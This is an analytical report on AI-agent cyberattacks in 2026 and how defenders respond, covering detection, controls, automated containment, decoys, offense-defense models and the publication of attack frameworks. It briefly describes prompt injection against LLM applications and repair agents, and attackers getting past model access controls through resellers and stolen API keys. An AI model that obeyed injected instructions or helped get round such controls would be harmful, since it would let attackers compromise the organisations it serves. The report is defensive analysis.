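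None of these signs is proof, because backup software also sends requests in bursts and an administrator's script can create 50 accounts in a few seconds. A sequence of events is more convincing. For example, if a web server's account fails to log in to a database, then succeeds a minute later with a password from a file it has just opened, there are few innocent explanations.

### Noise as a sign of an amateur

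Skilled intruders traditionally tried to avoid attention, so analysts learned to attribute loud, clumsy activity to amateurs and investigate it last. This made sense when the noise reflected the attacker's own habits. When an attacker uses an agent, most of the noise comes from the software framework that runs the agent, which interacts with anything it finds.

Attackers who make basic mistakes can still succeed. Storm-0940, the group behind the ConnectWise attack, gained lasting access at many organisations, even though its failed logins to locked accounts could reasonably have made its members look like beginners.

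The noise still gives defenders something to detect, but it doesn't show how dangerous the intruder is. A student and an intelligence officer may look much alike while running the same framework against a website. Defenders can learn more about the danger from what the intruder does with the first successful login.

### Failed attempts

A blocked login used to be fairly reassuring, because a script would keep repeating the same failure and a person working by hand might well move on to another target. According to Faisal, agents read the error messages, adjust, and try every interface, setting and credential they can find. If each new approach has a 5% chance of success, an agent that makes 20 independent attempts has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

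An attacker whose attempts fail has to try a different approach. Storm-0940 achieved nothing with its attempts on locked accounts, but it then moved on to stolen ConnectWise credentials. A company that had blocked the password guessing would have been wrong to conclude that the attack was over.

A good control can withstand an agent that keeps changing its approach. In one case in the FBI's November alert, agents tried several ways to reach the servers that manage accounts for a whole network, and endpoint protection blocked them. But an intruder had already got far enough inside to try, so the victim still had to investigate.

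The NCSC also recommends rate limits, which cap the number of requests that an account, key or login session can make in a given time. These limits slow an agent even if nobody notices the attack. An agent that tries 100 passwords a second gets through a list of 10,000 in under two minutes. If the system accepts only ten attempts an hour, the same list takes nearly six weeks.

Some attackers still give up when they meet stronger security, as the criminal behind the FortiGate attacks did. A defender usually can't tell from one failed attempt whether the attacker will give up, so it makes sense to check what else the same account has been doing.

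### Controls that do not depend on speed

Other defences work even if the attacker is fast, indiscriminate and persistent, because they remove a way to attack. Defenders don't have to respond in time, and later attempts are no more likely to work than the first.

Strong authentication can still protect accounts when attackers use AI agents. CISA recommends multifactor authentication that resists phishing. The user needs something besides a password, typically a cryptographic key on a phone or small security device. The device uses the key only with the genuine website and never sends it out, so a fake login page can't collect it. An agent can't guess the key either, however fast it works. CISA also tells organisations to remove older login methods, because an attacker who can use one may not need the key.

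This control has a gap, because programs have accounts too. Todd notes in *FBI ARTEX Alert* that intruders often log in using access that an organisation has already granted. The FBI warns that attackers are taking over the accounts and access tokens of software services, whose activity blends into normal business. It recommends replacing permanent machine credentials with short-lived ones that permit only specific tasks. A token that expires after an hour is useless to an agent that finds it in old files. But an agent that steals a token from a running system can use it within seconds, so short lifetimes protect much less against live theft.

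Least privilege limits what a stolen account can do. If a receptionist's account has no access to the payroll, an agent can't use it to read the payroll, however fast the agent works. CISA applies the principle to machines too, and advises that public-facing devices reach only the internal resources they need. Least privilege can't make every account harmless, because some services need broad access to do their job, as ConnectWise's backup service did.

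Separating networks still protects machines from AI agents when the separation is complete. If nothing connects a factory's control systems to its office computers, an agent in the office network can't send commands to the control systems, no matter how many routes it tries. But most separation is partial and depends on software rules about which machines may communicate. Those rules tend to accumulate exceptions, such as access added for a contractor and never removed, and an agent that tries every route is likely to find them.

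Exposing fewer services to the internet helps because an attacker can't break into a service that is no longer there. Roth argues for "defensive minimalism", in which an organisation keeps only the capabilities that people need for their jobs. In the earlier example, going from 200 minor systems to 100 lowers the chance of at least one easy opening from 87% to 63%. If the owners also use the time they save to halve the rate of weaknesses in the remaining systems, the chance falls to 39%. That is a large improvement, but an organisation that has done both will still quite often have an easy opening.

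Backups can still work when other defences have failed. An agent may encrypt a network faster than a person could, but it can't damage a backup it can't reach. The owner also has to practise restoring from the backup, because an untested copy may be incomplete. Cisco Talos considers it highly likely that AI agent frameworks will eventually steal data and then launch ransomware without human help, which would make backups more important.

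Backups do not undo theft, and most of the attacks that investigators have linked to agents so far involved stealing information or access. Backup systems are also attractive targets because they hold copies of everything. Attackers used a backup service to reach ConnectWise's customers, and the FBI recommends making the management tools for backup platforms accessible only from trusted networks.

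CISA notes that none of these defences is enough alone. They work regardless of the attacker's speed, but a capable enough attacker may still defeat them. AISI's Zero Energy network followed much of the standard advice, and two OpenAI models still got through it. Most of the attacks behind the NCSC's advice probably used weaker models, since the agency mentions cheap open ones. Good practice is therefore a better defence against the attacks of autumn 2026 than against what the strongest models can already do in a test.

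### Old advice and quieter tools

Much of this advice is at least ten years old, and the NCSC's 2016 white paper contains a good deal of it. Organisations reading about machine-speed attacks might expect newer advice.

Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who stopped the WannaCry worm in 2017, thinks that expectation comes from marketing. In MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026), he points out that attacks have spread automatically since the Morris worm of 1988, and argues that familiar preventive measures stop even the fastest attacks without AI. Brook, in *AI in cybersecurity*, written for the security company Red Canary, recommends going "back to the basics" because attackers' techniques and the signs they leave have stayed the same. Red Canary sells security monitoring and might gain from calling the threat unprecedented, so its view carries some extra weight.

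The Slammer worm failed on patched machines, which supports Hutchins. But an agent that meets a patched machine can try another attack. The old measures still work where an organisation has applied them, but an agent is much better than a worm at finding where it hasn't. Martin describes the NCSC's position similarly: established practices still apply, but AI reduces the margin for error.

The harder objection is that organisations have known this advice for years and not followed it. Replacing Ellis's airport computer would cost money and might interrupt flights. Leaving a minor weakness in place was often a sensible way to save money when few attackers would look for it. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, says the threat is growing because attackers can now find and exploit such tolerated weaknesses at scale. Repeating the advice won't fund the work, but organisations now have a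 stronger reason to pay for it.

Some of the advice has also changed in detail. The FBI points out that an occasional penetration test measures only how well an organisation resists attackers who work at human pace, and recommends automated testing to find routes to higher privileges before attackers do. If a company tests once a year and adds a badly configured server the week after a test, it might not discover the problem for another 51 weeks, while an agent might find it the afternoon the server is added.

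Agents are noisy and easy to detect at the moment, but the NCSC warns that this may change "if future frameworks prioritise stealth". A quieter agent would probably have to work more slowly, which would give defenders back some time. But an agent's operator loses very little by waiting, so spies in particular might accept the delay.

Some quieter agents may already be in use. The NCSC learned about many of these attacks from organisations that had noticed them, so its evidence will tend to overstate how noisy agents are. It may also overstate how easily good practice stops them, if the attackers who stayed hidden were more capable. Watching for bursts of traffic and rapid retries would be less useful against quieter agents, but restricting which files an account can read and switching off services would work just as well.

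## How defenders respond, and whether they can keep pace

Basic controls reduce the number of ways in, but even a careful organisation will sometimes have to remove an intruder. Several measures can speed up its response or make an agent's work harder, but all of them have drawbacks.

### Containment without waiting for a person

The FBI notice of 5 December 2026 recommends that organisations automate the main containment steps, such as revoking stolen credentials and isolating affected machines. Security staff then review what the software did and decide what else to do. This removes the hours an alert spends in a queue and the time it takes to find someone with the authority to act.

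The software will also sometimes isolate healthy machines. Real intrusions are rare, so even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a company has 10,000 machines, and each day its software wrongly flags one healthy machine in 1,000. One machine a month is compromised, and the software catches 90% of such cases. In a 30-day month, it isolates about 300 healthy machines and 0.9 compromised ones on average, so only about one isolation in 330 is justified. If 50 of the machines are essential to the business, the software will wrongly isolate one of them about every 20 days.

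A stricter detector would raise fewer false alarms but would probably miss more intrusions. The company can also choose which machines the software may isolate. Acting at once pays on average when

*q* × *L* > (1 − *q*) × *F*

where *q* is the probability that an alarm is real, *L* is the loss that acting now, rather than after a person's review, would prevent, and *F* is the cost of isolating a healthy machine. In this example, *L* has to be about 333 times *F*. If isolating a laptop by mistake costs $100 in lost work, the company should do it automatically when quick action would save more than about $33,000 in a real intrusion. If isolating the main server by mistake costs $50,000, quick action would have to save nearly $17 million.

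Some attacks cost more than that. Jaguar Land Rover put the direct costs of a 2025 attack at about £196 million (Constantin, 2026, *NCSC annual review*). But few intrusions cost that much, and *L* includes only the damage that a faster response would have prevented.

Agents increase *L*, because an intruder can now do more during an hour's delay. This supports following the FBI's advice on many more machines than before, though not on all of them. In *Agentic AI for Cyber Resilience*, Li and Zhu (2025) propose "adjustable autonomy", in which a defensive agent handles routine cases itself and passes ambiguous or high-impact ones to a person. But delay can do the most damage in high-impact cases. A milder automatic step may help, such as cutting off one suspicious account instead of the whole server.

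Reviewing a defensive step afterwards works best if staff can undo it. They can reconnect a laptop in minutes, but disconnecting a hospital monitor could do harm that a later review couldn't reverse. Attackers can also cause disruption by triggering a defence. The lockouts that defeated Storm-0940's password guessing may also have locked out the accounts' owners.

Containing an intruder quickly also means learning less about them. Li and Zhu describe the choice between isolating a machine, which may reveal that defenders have noticed, and letting the intruder continue in a controlled environment to see what they want. Watching was safer when a person had to type each command, so defenders need to be confident the environment is closed before they let an agent continue.

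### Credentials that expire and payments that wait

Short-lived credentials give an agent less to steal, but they make an organisation depend on the service that issues them. If 500 programs each need a new token every hour, a two-hour failure of that service could stop all 500, even without an attack. The service also becomes an attractive target. Some older programs can only store a fixed password, so their owners have to rewrite or replace them, which makes the change most expensive for organisations with many such programs.

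The FBI says organisations should build any AI tool they use to read emails, supplier invoices or customers' requests so that it can't start payments, modify records or change settings without a person's approval. An attacker may hide instructions in what the tool reads, and the tool may follow them. Telling the tool to be careful is not enough, so the limit has to be on what it is able to do.

*A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) covers 274 papers on agents and security. It describes an experiment in which injected instructions compromised 31 of 36 real applications built on language models. The experiment used models that are now old, so the proportion may be different today, but the danger was clearly real.

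Requiring human approval for everything is expensive. A company that pays 2,000 invoices a day and spends two minutes checking each one needs about 67 hours of work a day, which takes more than eight full-time employees. People who approve hundreds of ordinary payments may also stop looking closely. The company could require approval only for unusual payments, such as the first one to a new bank account, but a fraudulent payment that looks ordinary would then get through.

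### Sorting alerts with AI

An organisation that doesn't want software to act alone can still let it sort alerts. Suppose a company receives 1,000 alerts a day, of which one is real. Its analysts work round the clock and read ten an hour, or 240 a day. If they choose which to read at random, they miss the real one about three days in four. If an AI system first dismisses 90% of the false alerts and 5% of the real ones, the analysts can read all of the roughly 100 that remain, and the company misses a real alert about once every 20 days.

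Published results on AI triage are mixed. Shahriar and colleagues describe a system called CORTEX, in which separate agents analyse behaviour, collect evidence and reach a verdict that a person can audit. It reduced false alerts more than single agents did. But leading models failed badly in a 2026 test where they had to find malicious events in raw Windows logs without hints. Models may therefore be better at judging an alert that other software has raised than at noticing an intrusion by themselves. In one study, working security teams mostly used language models as assistants.

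AI can also help write the rules that raise the alerts. Another system in the survey turned threat reports into candidate rules for monitoring cloud services. It found 98% of what it should have (recall), and 92% of what it produced was correct (precision). This could shorten the weeks a new rule takes to go live in government, unless testing and approval take up most of that time.

An AI system that sorts alerts has to read text that attackers may have written, such as file and account names, so the FBI's rule for tools that read outside material makes sense here too. The system can recommend a change to the network, but a separate control should approve or block it.

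### Decoys for thorough intruders

A decoy is a fake system, file or credential that no employee has a reason to use. An agent is more likely than a person to touch one because it is more thorough. Suppose a company adds ten decoys to its 200 minor systems, and an intruder can't tell them apart. A person who tests ten of the 210 at random has a 39% chance of touching at least one decoy. An agent that tests all 210 is certain to touch one, and its chance of avoiding every decoy in the first half of its tests is below one in 1,000.

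Decoys also make automatic containment safer, because their alarms are more reliable. If nine in ten decoy alarms are real, acting quickly breaks even when it saves a ninth of the cost of a mistake in each real attack. For the main server in the earlier example, that is about $5,600 instead of nearly $17 million. The company could reasonably let software isolate that server when somebody uses a decoy password on it, even if it wouldn't for an ordinary alert.

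A company that uses decoys has to keep them convincing and make sure that its real staff and programs don't use them. The automated testing that the FBI recommends will also trigger the decoys, so the company has to tell its own tests from an attack without ignoring an intruder who imitates those tests. AI may reduce some of this work. Shahriar and colleagues cite a proposal to use language models to imitate the responses of industrial equipment, which would otherwise take specialist knowledge to fake.

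A decoy works only against an intruder who touches it. An intruder who already has a valid password and knows which system to open may never touch one. Operators will presumably also try to make their agents more cautious, but a cautious agent would still have to spend time checking whether each system was real.

### Finding and fixing flaws in bulk

Defenders can also use AI to remove flaws before anyone exploits them. Richard Horne of the NCSC said in early November that major technology providers now fix hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). He said the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, had patched more than 1,000 in a month. At the time, experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in exploitation.

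The British government has also tested advanced models on its own networks. Project DROMOS began as a four-week pilot and expanded into live government systems, where it found "hundreds of potential security issues", some of them critical. People still have to confirm each issue and fix it. The government has allocated £70 million to a centre that will look for vulnerabilities across critical infrastructure and the wider economy.

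AI is less reliable at writing fixes than readers might infer from these numbers. Shahriar and colleagues report that even the best repair agents had low success rates when their patches had to both remove the vulnerability and keep the program working. In another experiment, researchers used misleading bug reports to get agents to write patches that passed the usual tests but added serious flaws. Somebody therefore has to review the patches, which reduces the time saved.

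Users often take longer to install a fix than vendors take to write it. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) cites figures from Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for zero-days. Vendors met the team's deadline, normally 90 days, for fixing 96.9% of the flaws it reported. Many attacks succeed long after a fix is released because users haven't installed it.

Some users can't install a security fix until another company releases an update. Heartbleed, a flaw that became public in 2014, affected OpenSSL, a program that encrypts internet traffic. The fix was simple, and users of ordinary web servers could apply it quickly. But many manufacturers had built the affected software into products such as network firewalls and industrial control systems. Their customers waited weeks for an update, or never received one if the manufacturer had gone out of business. Finding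 such flaws faster would not have helped those customers much.

### Why attack agents get more freedom

Attack agents in published research act with far more autonomy than defensive ones. Shahriar and colleagues rated how much authority designers gave to 47 systems built only for attack and 35 built only for defence.

| What the system may do | Attack systems | Defensive systems |
|---|---|---|
| Only make recommendations | 0 | 5 |
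| Assist a person | 3 | 15 |
| Do part of the work, with approval for critical decisions | 5 | 10 |
| Work from start to finish with little or no human involvement | 39 | 5 |

The most autonomous group includes 83% of the attack systems but only 14% of the defensive ones. Shahriar and colleagues think this reflects differences in acceptable risk and accountability as well as in technical ability. A failed attack usually does the attacker little harm, because the agent can try again or move to another target. A defensive agent that wrongly disconnects a server may stop a business, and someone at the company will have to account for the mistake.

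The operators of GTG-1002 may have kept their approval steps for the same reason. How much autonomy an agent gets seems to depend more on how serious its mistakes would be than on whether it attacks or defends.

The survey probably overstates the gap in practice. It counts research papers rather than products, and researchers usually test attack agents on systems where a failure harms nobody. It also leaves out automation too simple to be called an agent, such as the security software that has blocked known malware without human approval for decades.

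Britain plans to give defensive agents a larger role through a programme called Cyber Shield. Security companies and open-source developers will build agents to work inside organisations across the country, using a platform and threat intelligence from the NCSC. The first phase has £60 million in funding and will focus on detecting and blocking attacks. A shared system can protect many organisations at once, but it can also spread a mistake to all of them. In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, by Microsoft's estimate, with no attacker involved.

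### Who gains as both sides invest

Irregular's *Offense at Scale* argues that AI helps attackers more than defenders, because attackers can concentrate on the weakest point while defenders have to protect everything. Hutchins and colleagues drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the kill chain, the series of steps an attacker must complete, because defenders can stop an intrusion by blocking any one of them. Each argument is right about part of an intrusion, since an attacker needs only one way in but usually has several steps left after that. Irregular's argument is therefore strongest for organisations that protect their outer systems but don't monitor their internal ones.

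Mishcon de Reya's *Five Eyes on AIs* (2026) summarises a joint statement of 22 June in which cyber agencies from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) warned that advanced AI would probably increase the risk to businesses and governments over the coming months. Martin quotes the alliance as saying that "The timeline is not years, it is months". The agencies expected AI to change both attack and defence, so they did not quite predict that attackers would lead. But the rise in AI-assisted attacks that David Chismon of the NCSC reported in November is consistent with their warning.

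The NCSC is more optimistic about the longer term. In its annual review, which Martin quotes, it expects that the "structural advantage will remain with defenders", because they own or run the systems, can monitor and change them, and decide what behaviour is acceptable. For example, an intruder has to find the payroll server, which its owner can move. A company that has lost track of its servers has little of this advantage. The NCSC adds that the advantage "is not a given" and depends on clear direction, investment and disciplined adoption.

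Both views could be right about different periods. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) explains how the advantage could move from one side to the other. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that writers use "offence–defence balance" to mean several things, including how difficult attacks are and how much damage they do. Garfinkel and Dafoe use it to mean how effective each side's investment is compared with the other's.

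In their model, a system contains *N* undiscovered flaws. The attacker makes enough effort to find *A* of them and the defender enough to find *D*. A flaw is useful to the attacker only if the defender hasn't found it too. If the two sides search independently and neither effort exceeds *N*, the expected number of zero-days the attacker gets is

*A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*

When attackers and defenders search for flaws with equal effort, more effort on both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later. Suppose there are ten flaws. If each side finds one, they will probably find different ones, so the attacker gets an average of 0.9 zero-days, meaning flaws the defender hasn't found. If each side finds five, the attacker gets 2.5 on average. If each finds nine, the defender has missed only one, and the attacker's average falls back to 0.9.

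Garfinkel and Dafoe treat better tools for finding flaws as an increase in both sides' investment. AI could therefore favour attackers in the short term and defenders later. If both sides use similar models, they may tend to find the same flaws, which would favour the defender. This would depend partly on who gets access to the strongest models.

However, the model assumes that nobody adds new flaws during the search. Real software changes constantly, and AI now writes a lot of it. Garfinkel and Dafoe think defenders have the long-term advantage only if they can find most of their flaws faster than new ones appear. The thousand Linux patches in a month are encouraging, but we can't tell from that number alone how many flaws remain or how quickly developers are adding more.

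The model also treats a flaw as harmless once the defender has found it. By "the defender" Garfinkel and Dafoe mean everyone with an interest in patching the software, which includes both the vendor that finds a flaw and the hospital that has to install the fix. The table adds an organisation that fixes only 40% of the flaws the defending side finds. (This variation is not in their paper.)

| Flaws each side finds, out of ten | Flaws left for the attacker if defenders fix all they find | Flaws left if the organisation fixes 40% |
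|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| 7 | 2.1 | 5.0 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 5.8 |
| 10 | 0 | 6.0 |

An organisation that is slow to fix flaws never reaches the point where better tools for finding them help it more than they help attackers. Each improvement gives attackers more flaws to exploit, even though defenders can search just as well. Most of the weaknesses attackers exploited in autumn 2026 were ones defenders already knew how to fix.

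### Organisations that cannot patch or automate

A single answer to whether attackers or defenders gain more would be misleading. A brief from Harvard's Belfer Center argues that the balance between them is meaningful only for specific operations between specific adversaries. Google defending its own software against spies is in a very different position from a clinic with one IT employee and an old booking system.

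Murphy and Stone call these two kinds of defender leading-edge and trailing-edge organisations. Leading-edge organisations have the staff and money to use new defensive tools, and some already look for flaws in other companies' software. Trailing-edge organisations rely on old systems and struggle with ordinary precautions. Murphy and Stone cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks and 40% used two-factor authentication.

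Trailing-edge organisations benefit when a supplier uses AI to fix a product they have, provided they install the update. AI could also keep a list of their machines and identify which ones need a particular patch. Murphy and Stone think such a tool would have found the forgotten server through which attackers entered Equifax, the American credit agency, in 2017. But every company's network is different, so setting one up takes money and skilled people.

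An attack often persuades a company to spend more on security, but the company can't catch up immediately. Equifax had spent two years on a security modernisation plan before it was attacked and had not met several of the plan's main goals. If many companies are attacked in the same few months, they will also compete for the same specialists. In August 2025, before criminals adopted the ARTEX framework, Murphy and Stone predicted more attacks on such organisations, and their prediction has held up fairly well. The NCSC had warned in May 2025 of a growing divide between organisations that keep pace with AI-enabled threats and those that don't.

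Organisations that can't defend themselves can pay a specialist to do it. Lawfare's *Understanding the Offense's Systemwide Advantage in Cyberspace* recommends defences that protect many organisations at once, because attackers already attack many at once. Automatic software updates from a supplier are one example, and Cyber Shield is meant to be another. Organisations that rely on a specialist depend heavily on its security, as ConnectWise's customers discovered.

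A company may also leave a weakness in place because much of the harm from an attack would fall on other people. When criminals attacked Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, in 2021, for example, drivers in the South rushed to buy petrol. The British government plans to consult on making technology companies liable for breaches caused by their insecure products. Liability could give suppliers a stronger reason to fix their products, but it would not replace the old systems customers already use.

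### The NCSC's assessment to 2028

The NCSC assesses the threat to 2028 in *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* and gives further judgements in its annual review of 3 November 2026. It uses a British government yardstick that assigns a probability range to each term for likelihood, so "highly likely" means 80–90%.

| Judgement | Term | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028 | Highly likely | 80–90% |
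| China, Russia and other states will routinely use AI in cyber operations to pursue geopolitical goals by 2028 | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| AI will increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile actors | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Attackers will use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale by 2028 | Likely | 55–75% |
| AI will fundamentally change the goals of hostile actors | Unlikely | 25–35% |

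Constantin reports the first two judgements. The third and fifth come from the NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), and the fourth from *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* by RUSI, a British defence research institute. The fourth already looks cautious, since by late November the NCSC was describing agents that exploited familiar weaknesses in several sectors.

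The NCSC also thinks China is the state best placed to use AI against critical infrastructure, and that it is highly likely to have the intent. The review's statement that defenders will keep a structural advantage, at least as Martin quotes it, includes no term like "highly likely" to show how confident the NCSC is.

The NCSC's ransomware forecast rates an AI-powered attack on the UK's critical infrastructure within two years as "highly likely", which leaves a 10–20% chance that no such attack happens. The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026) makes it sound close to certain. The forecast also covers the whole country. If Britain had 1,000 operators of critical infrastructure with independent risks, a chance of about 0.2% for each would make at least one attack 85% likely. The NCSC predicts that attackers will use AI-powered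 malware in such an attack, which doesn't necessarily mean that the attack will cause a blackout.

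## Publishing and restricting tools that serve both testers and attackers

The automated testing that the FBI recommends uses software that could also help an intruder find a way into a network. Agentic offensive frameworks are dual-use in this way. According to Martin, the NCSC traces them to red teaming, in which an organisation has people attack it to test its defences.

### Permission, and what software can check

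Penetration testers and criminals both look for exposed systems, try to exploit weaknesses, collect credentials and see what those credentials let them reach. A tester does this under a contract that names the systems, sets the dates and usually forbids certain actions. The contract makes the work legal, but nothing in the network traffic proves that it exists.

The two jobs differ more towards the end, when a tester writes a report and a criminal copies data in bulk or encrypts it. A tool could block bulk copying and encryption without hindering testers much. But by then the criminal has access to the network and can finish the job with other software, or sell the access.

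In a few cases, software can check whether a user has permission to run a test. Before testing a website, it could require the user to place a file there, as companies that issue web security certificates do to confirm that a customer controls a site. The check is less useful inside a company's network, where some machines may belong to suppliers. An intruder who has taken over a server can also place the file, and if the tool is open source, a user can delete the check from the code.

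CyberStrikeAI, the framework used in the 16-day cloud intrusion that Elastic reconstructed, came with a warning to use it only on systems the user owned or had explicit permission to test. The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026) reports that the warning did little to stop attackers.

### Metasploit and Cobalt Strike

*The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) traces the dispute over releasing attack tools back to the 1990s. Supporters of "full disclosure" wanted researchers to publish flaws and tools to force vendors and users to act. Vendors generally preferred researchers to report a flaw privately and wait for a patch.

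Much of the argument centred on Metasploit, a free collection of working exploits released in 2003. Its supporters could point out that administrators can run an exploit to check that a patch has worked, small testing companies don't have to write their own exploits, and students can practise with realistic tools. Happe and colleagues cite two studies of hacking courses, which both concluded that competent defenders have to learn attack techniques. The studies recommended supervision, codes of conduct and certification as safeguards.

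The objection to publishing such tools is that they also save attackers work, as a published exploit did for Slammer's author. Publication does most harm to organisations that patch slowly, which are also the least likely to test themselves with Metasploit. A tool can therefore make well-run organisations safer and others less safe, so its overall effect is hard to judge.

Cobalt Strike is a commercial product, so its owner, Fortra, has more control over it. Fortra screens buyers, but criminals have used unlicensed copies for years. In 2023 Fortra, Microsoft and an American health-sector group obtained a US court order against servers running such copies. The following year, police led by Britain's National Crime Agency gave hosting companies a list of 690 internet addresses, and the companies took 593 of them offline. Fortra said in 2025 that the number of unauthorised copies it observed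 had fallen by 80% in two years.

That is the vendor's own count, and some attackers probably moved to other tools. Still, it suggests that a determined owner can make a widely pirated tool harder to misuse. Fortra had a licence to enforce, help from the courts and several years to do it. The developer of a free framework has no such licence to enforce, because they have given everyone permission to copy it.

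Happe and colleagues argue that agents, unlike these older tools, combine three traits: their behaviour is hard to predict, the range of damage they could do is open-ended, and people with little training can use them. Metasploit also gave more people access to exploits, but it came with a fixed set and the operator chose the target.

Private disclosure hardly works for agents. A researcher who writes an exploit for one flaw can warn the vendor and hold back the code until there is a patch. Someone who writes an agentic framework has no particular vendor to warn, because the framework could find flaws in almost anything. Users can also make the framework more capable after its release by connecting it to a newer model, so an author who decides it is too weak to be dangerous may be right for only a few months.

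### ARTEX's release and withdrawal

A developer who uses the name Autumn-27 and writes in Chinese published ARTEX on the code-sharing site GitHub in the summer of 2026. Greig dates the release to August, but the FBI dates it to July and says the tool has been misused since at least August. Within ten weeks, an estimated 1,500 to 2,000 GitHub users had marked it as a favourite.

On 7 October CrowdStrike said that the suspect in the South Korean bank attacks had used ARTEX and Anthropic's Claude Code. ARTEX's developer responded the next day, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese developer makes ARTEX AI agent closed-source after Korean bank hack* (2026). The developer said that ARTEX was meant to help organisations test and improve their security, opposed any illegal use of it, and denied responsibility for what lawbreakers did. The developer also said the project would become closed source, with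 no more public versions or support.

The withdrawal removed the official copy of ARTEX but none of the others. For *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’*, Cox (2026) spoke to several people who were still offering it for anyone to download. The FBI lists modified copies, regional variations, archived copies and a commercial version called ARTEX PRO. About 90% of the ARTEX consoles that Intezer counted by late November first appeared after the withdrawal.

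The withdrawal didn't necessarily cause that growth, because many people had also learned from news of the bank attacks that the tool existed and worked. The withdrawal may have slowed ARTEX's improvement by removing its main developer. Nobody can tell how quickly the tool would have spread without the withdrawal.

ThreatBook, a Chinese security company, bought CyberStrikeAI towards the end of September and discontinued the open-source version about two months later because attackers were abusing it. By then users had made more than 1,300 forks (copies that other people can develop separately), and The Hacker News found independent ones still online. ThreatBook warned users to question whether such copies were safe.

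Withdrawing a tool after copies have spread may inconvenience honest users more than attackers. Once the official version is gone, anyone who wants the tool has to use a copy that might contain a hidden backdoor. A criminal can take that risk or check the code, but a company testing its own network has more to lose.

### What researchers have counted

In what is still the largest study of misuse, Guru and colleagues examined what people asked one company's models to do. They found that 80% of the banned accounts had misused Claude Code, an ordinary programming tool available to millions of people. Controls on dedicated attack frameworks would not have covered Claude Code. The study did not measure how many attacks would have failed without the company's models.

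Counts of ARTEX consoles show that the tool spread, but not who was using it. TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* reported in early November that researchers had found more than 1,400 exposed installations, at least a tenth of them alongside other malicious tools. That tenth could include some authorised work, since penetration testers use many of the same tools as attackers, and the rest could include many criminals who kept their other tools elsewhere.

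The benefits are easiest to see in software development. According to Happe and colleagues, Mozilla made 423 security fixes to its Firefox browser in April 2026, about 20 times the monthly average for 2025. Firefox 150 alone included 271 fixes that Mozilla attributed to Claude Mythos Preview. These fixes are better evidence than a count of suspected flaws because they are completed repairs. However, Anthropic had restricted access to the model, so the case supports giving defenders strong tools but not publishing those tools.

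Automated testing can also burden defenders. The developers of cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, received so many poor AI-generated security reports that the share of valid reports fell from about 15% to 5% in 2025. They stopped paying rewards for reports in early 2026. Reports have since improved so much that the project's founder spends hours a day on good ones. This case illustrates the work of reviewing reports but provides little evidence about how often intrusions occur.

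Nobody seems to have counted how many weaknesses organisations fixed because of ARTEX, or how many of the attacks would have happened without it. The second would be especially hard to estimate, because stronger and cheaper models arrived at about the same time as ARTEX. Whether publication does more harm than good is therefore still a matter of judgement.

### Controls on publishing code

The decision to publish a tool matters more than any decision to withdraw it later, because developers can't recall the first few hundred downloads. Happe and colleagues think developers should withhold a tool if it would help attackers much more than defenders. They also want conferences and journals to require researchers to assess who would benefit from their code, what safeguards it has and whether anyone could reverse its release.

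The idea of reviewing such tools comes from the life sciences, where review boards look at research that could help someone make a biological weapon. Happe and colleagues point out that the expense of setting up a biological laboratory limits how many people could misuse a published method. But a downloaded framework costs very little to run, so a mistake in reviewing it would matter almost immediately.

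Review can keep a university or company from publishing something careless, but it doesn't reach a pseudonymous developer who never submits code for review. Someone else may also build the same thing. Besides ARTEX, the NCSC named Cairn, PentAGI, RedAmon, Xalgorix and Darkmoon, and said that "different tools come and go".

Attackers don't need a framework made for hacking. UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* describes a campaign that researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks analysed in July 2026. The operator combined a DeepSeek model with Hermes Agent, a general open-source framework for running AI agents, gave it a single instruction and left it to work. A publication rule broad enough to cover Hermes Agent would also cover a lot of ordinary software.

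A skilled attacker can assemble an attack agent from general parts, but an unskilled one may need one that someone else has built. Limits on publishing ready-made frameworks are therefore most useful against the people with little technical expertise whom the FBI worries about, and would do very little to stop an intelligence agency.

### Controls on access to models

ARTEX contains no AI model, so its users have to connect one. In principle, a company that runs a model on its own servers can refuse to serve an attacker, and the framework does nothing without a model.

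Attackers can choose another company's model. The FBI reports that Chinese models were the most common in the attacker-controlled installations that analysts examined, and that DeepSeek's Flash models dominated. It attributes this to their capability, low cost and lack of visible safeguards against use in attacks. The finding may not apply to attackers who hid their installations better, but it means stricter rules at Anthropic or OpenAI would not have affected much of the known ARTEX activity.

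DeepSeek could monitor its own service too, and the Chinese government could require it to. Monitoring wouldn't help once an attacker has downloaded a model, because the developer can't disable the copy or update its safeguards.

Attackers can also use models whose developers would have refused them access. The NCSC said that attackers combine frameworks with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell on access to a company's model. The company may then see only the reseller's account, and if it bans that account, the attacker can buy from another reseller. API keys stolen from paying customers cause a similar problem.

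*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (NSA, CISA and FBI, September 2026) describes companies that allegedly used American models' answers to train their own. They gained access partly through a grey market of intermediaries that gets around geographic restrictions and makes users harder to trace. Although the advisory concerns distillation rather than cyberattacks, it gives some idea of how organised this trade is. It is evidence that large buyers can evade access rules, but it doesn't show how many intruders use the same market.

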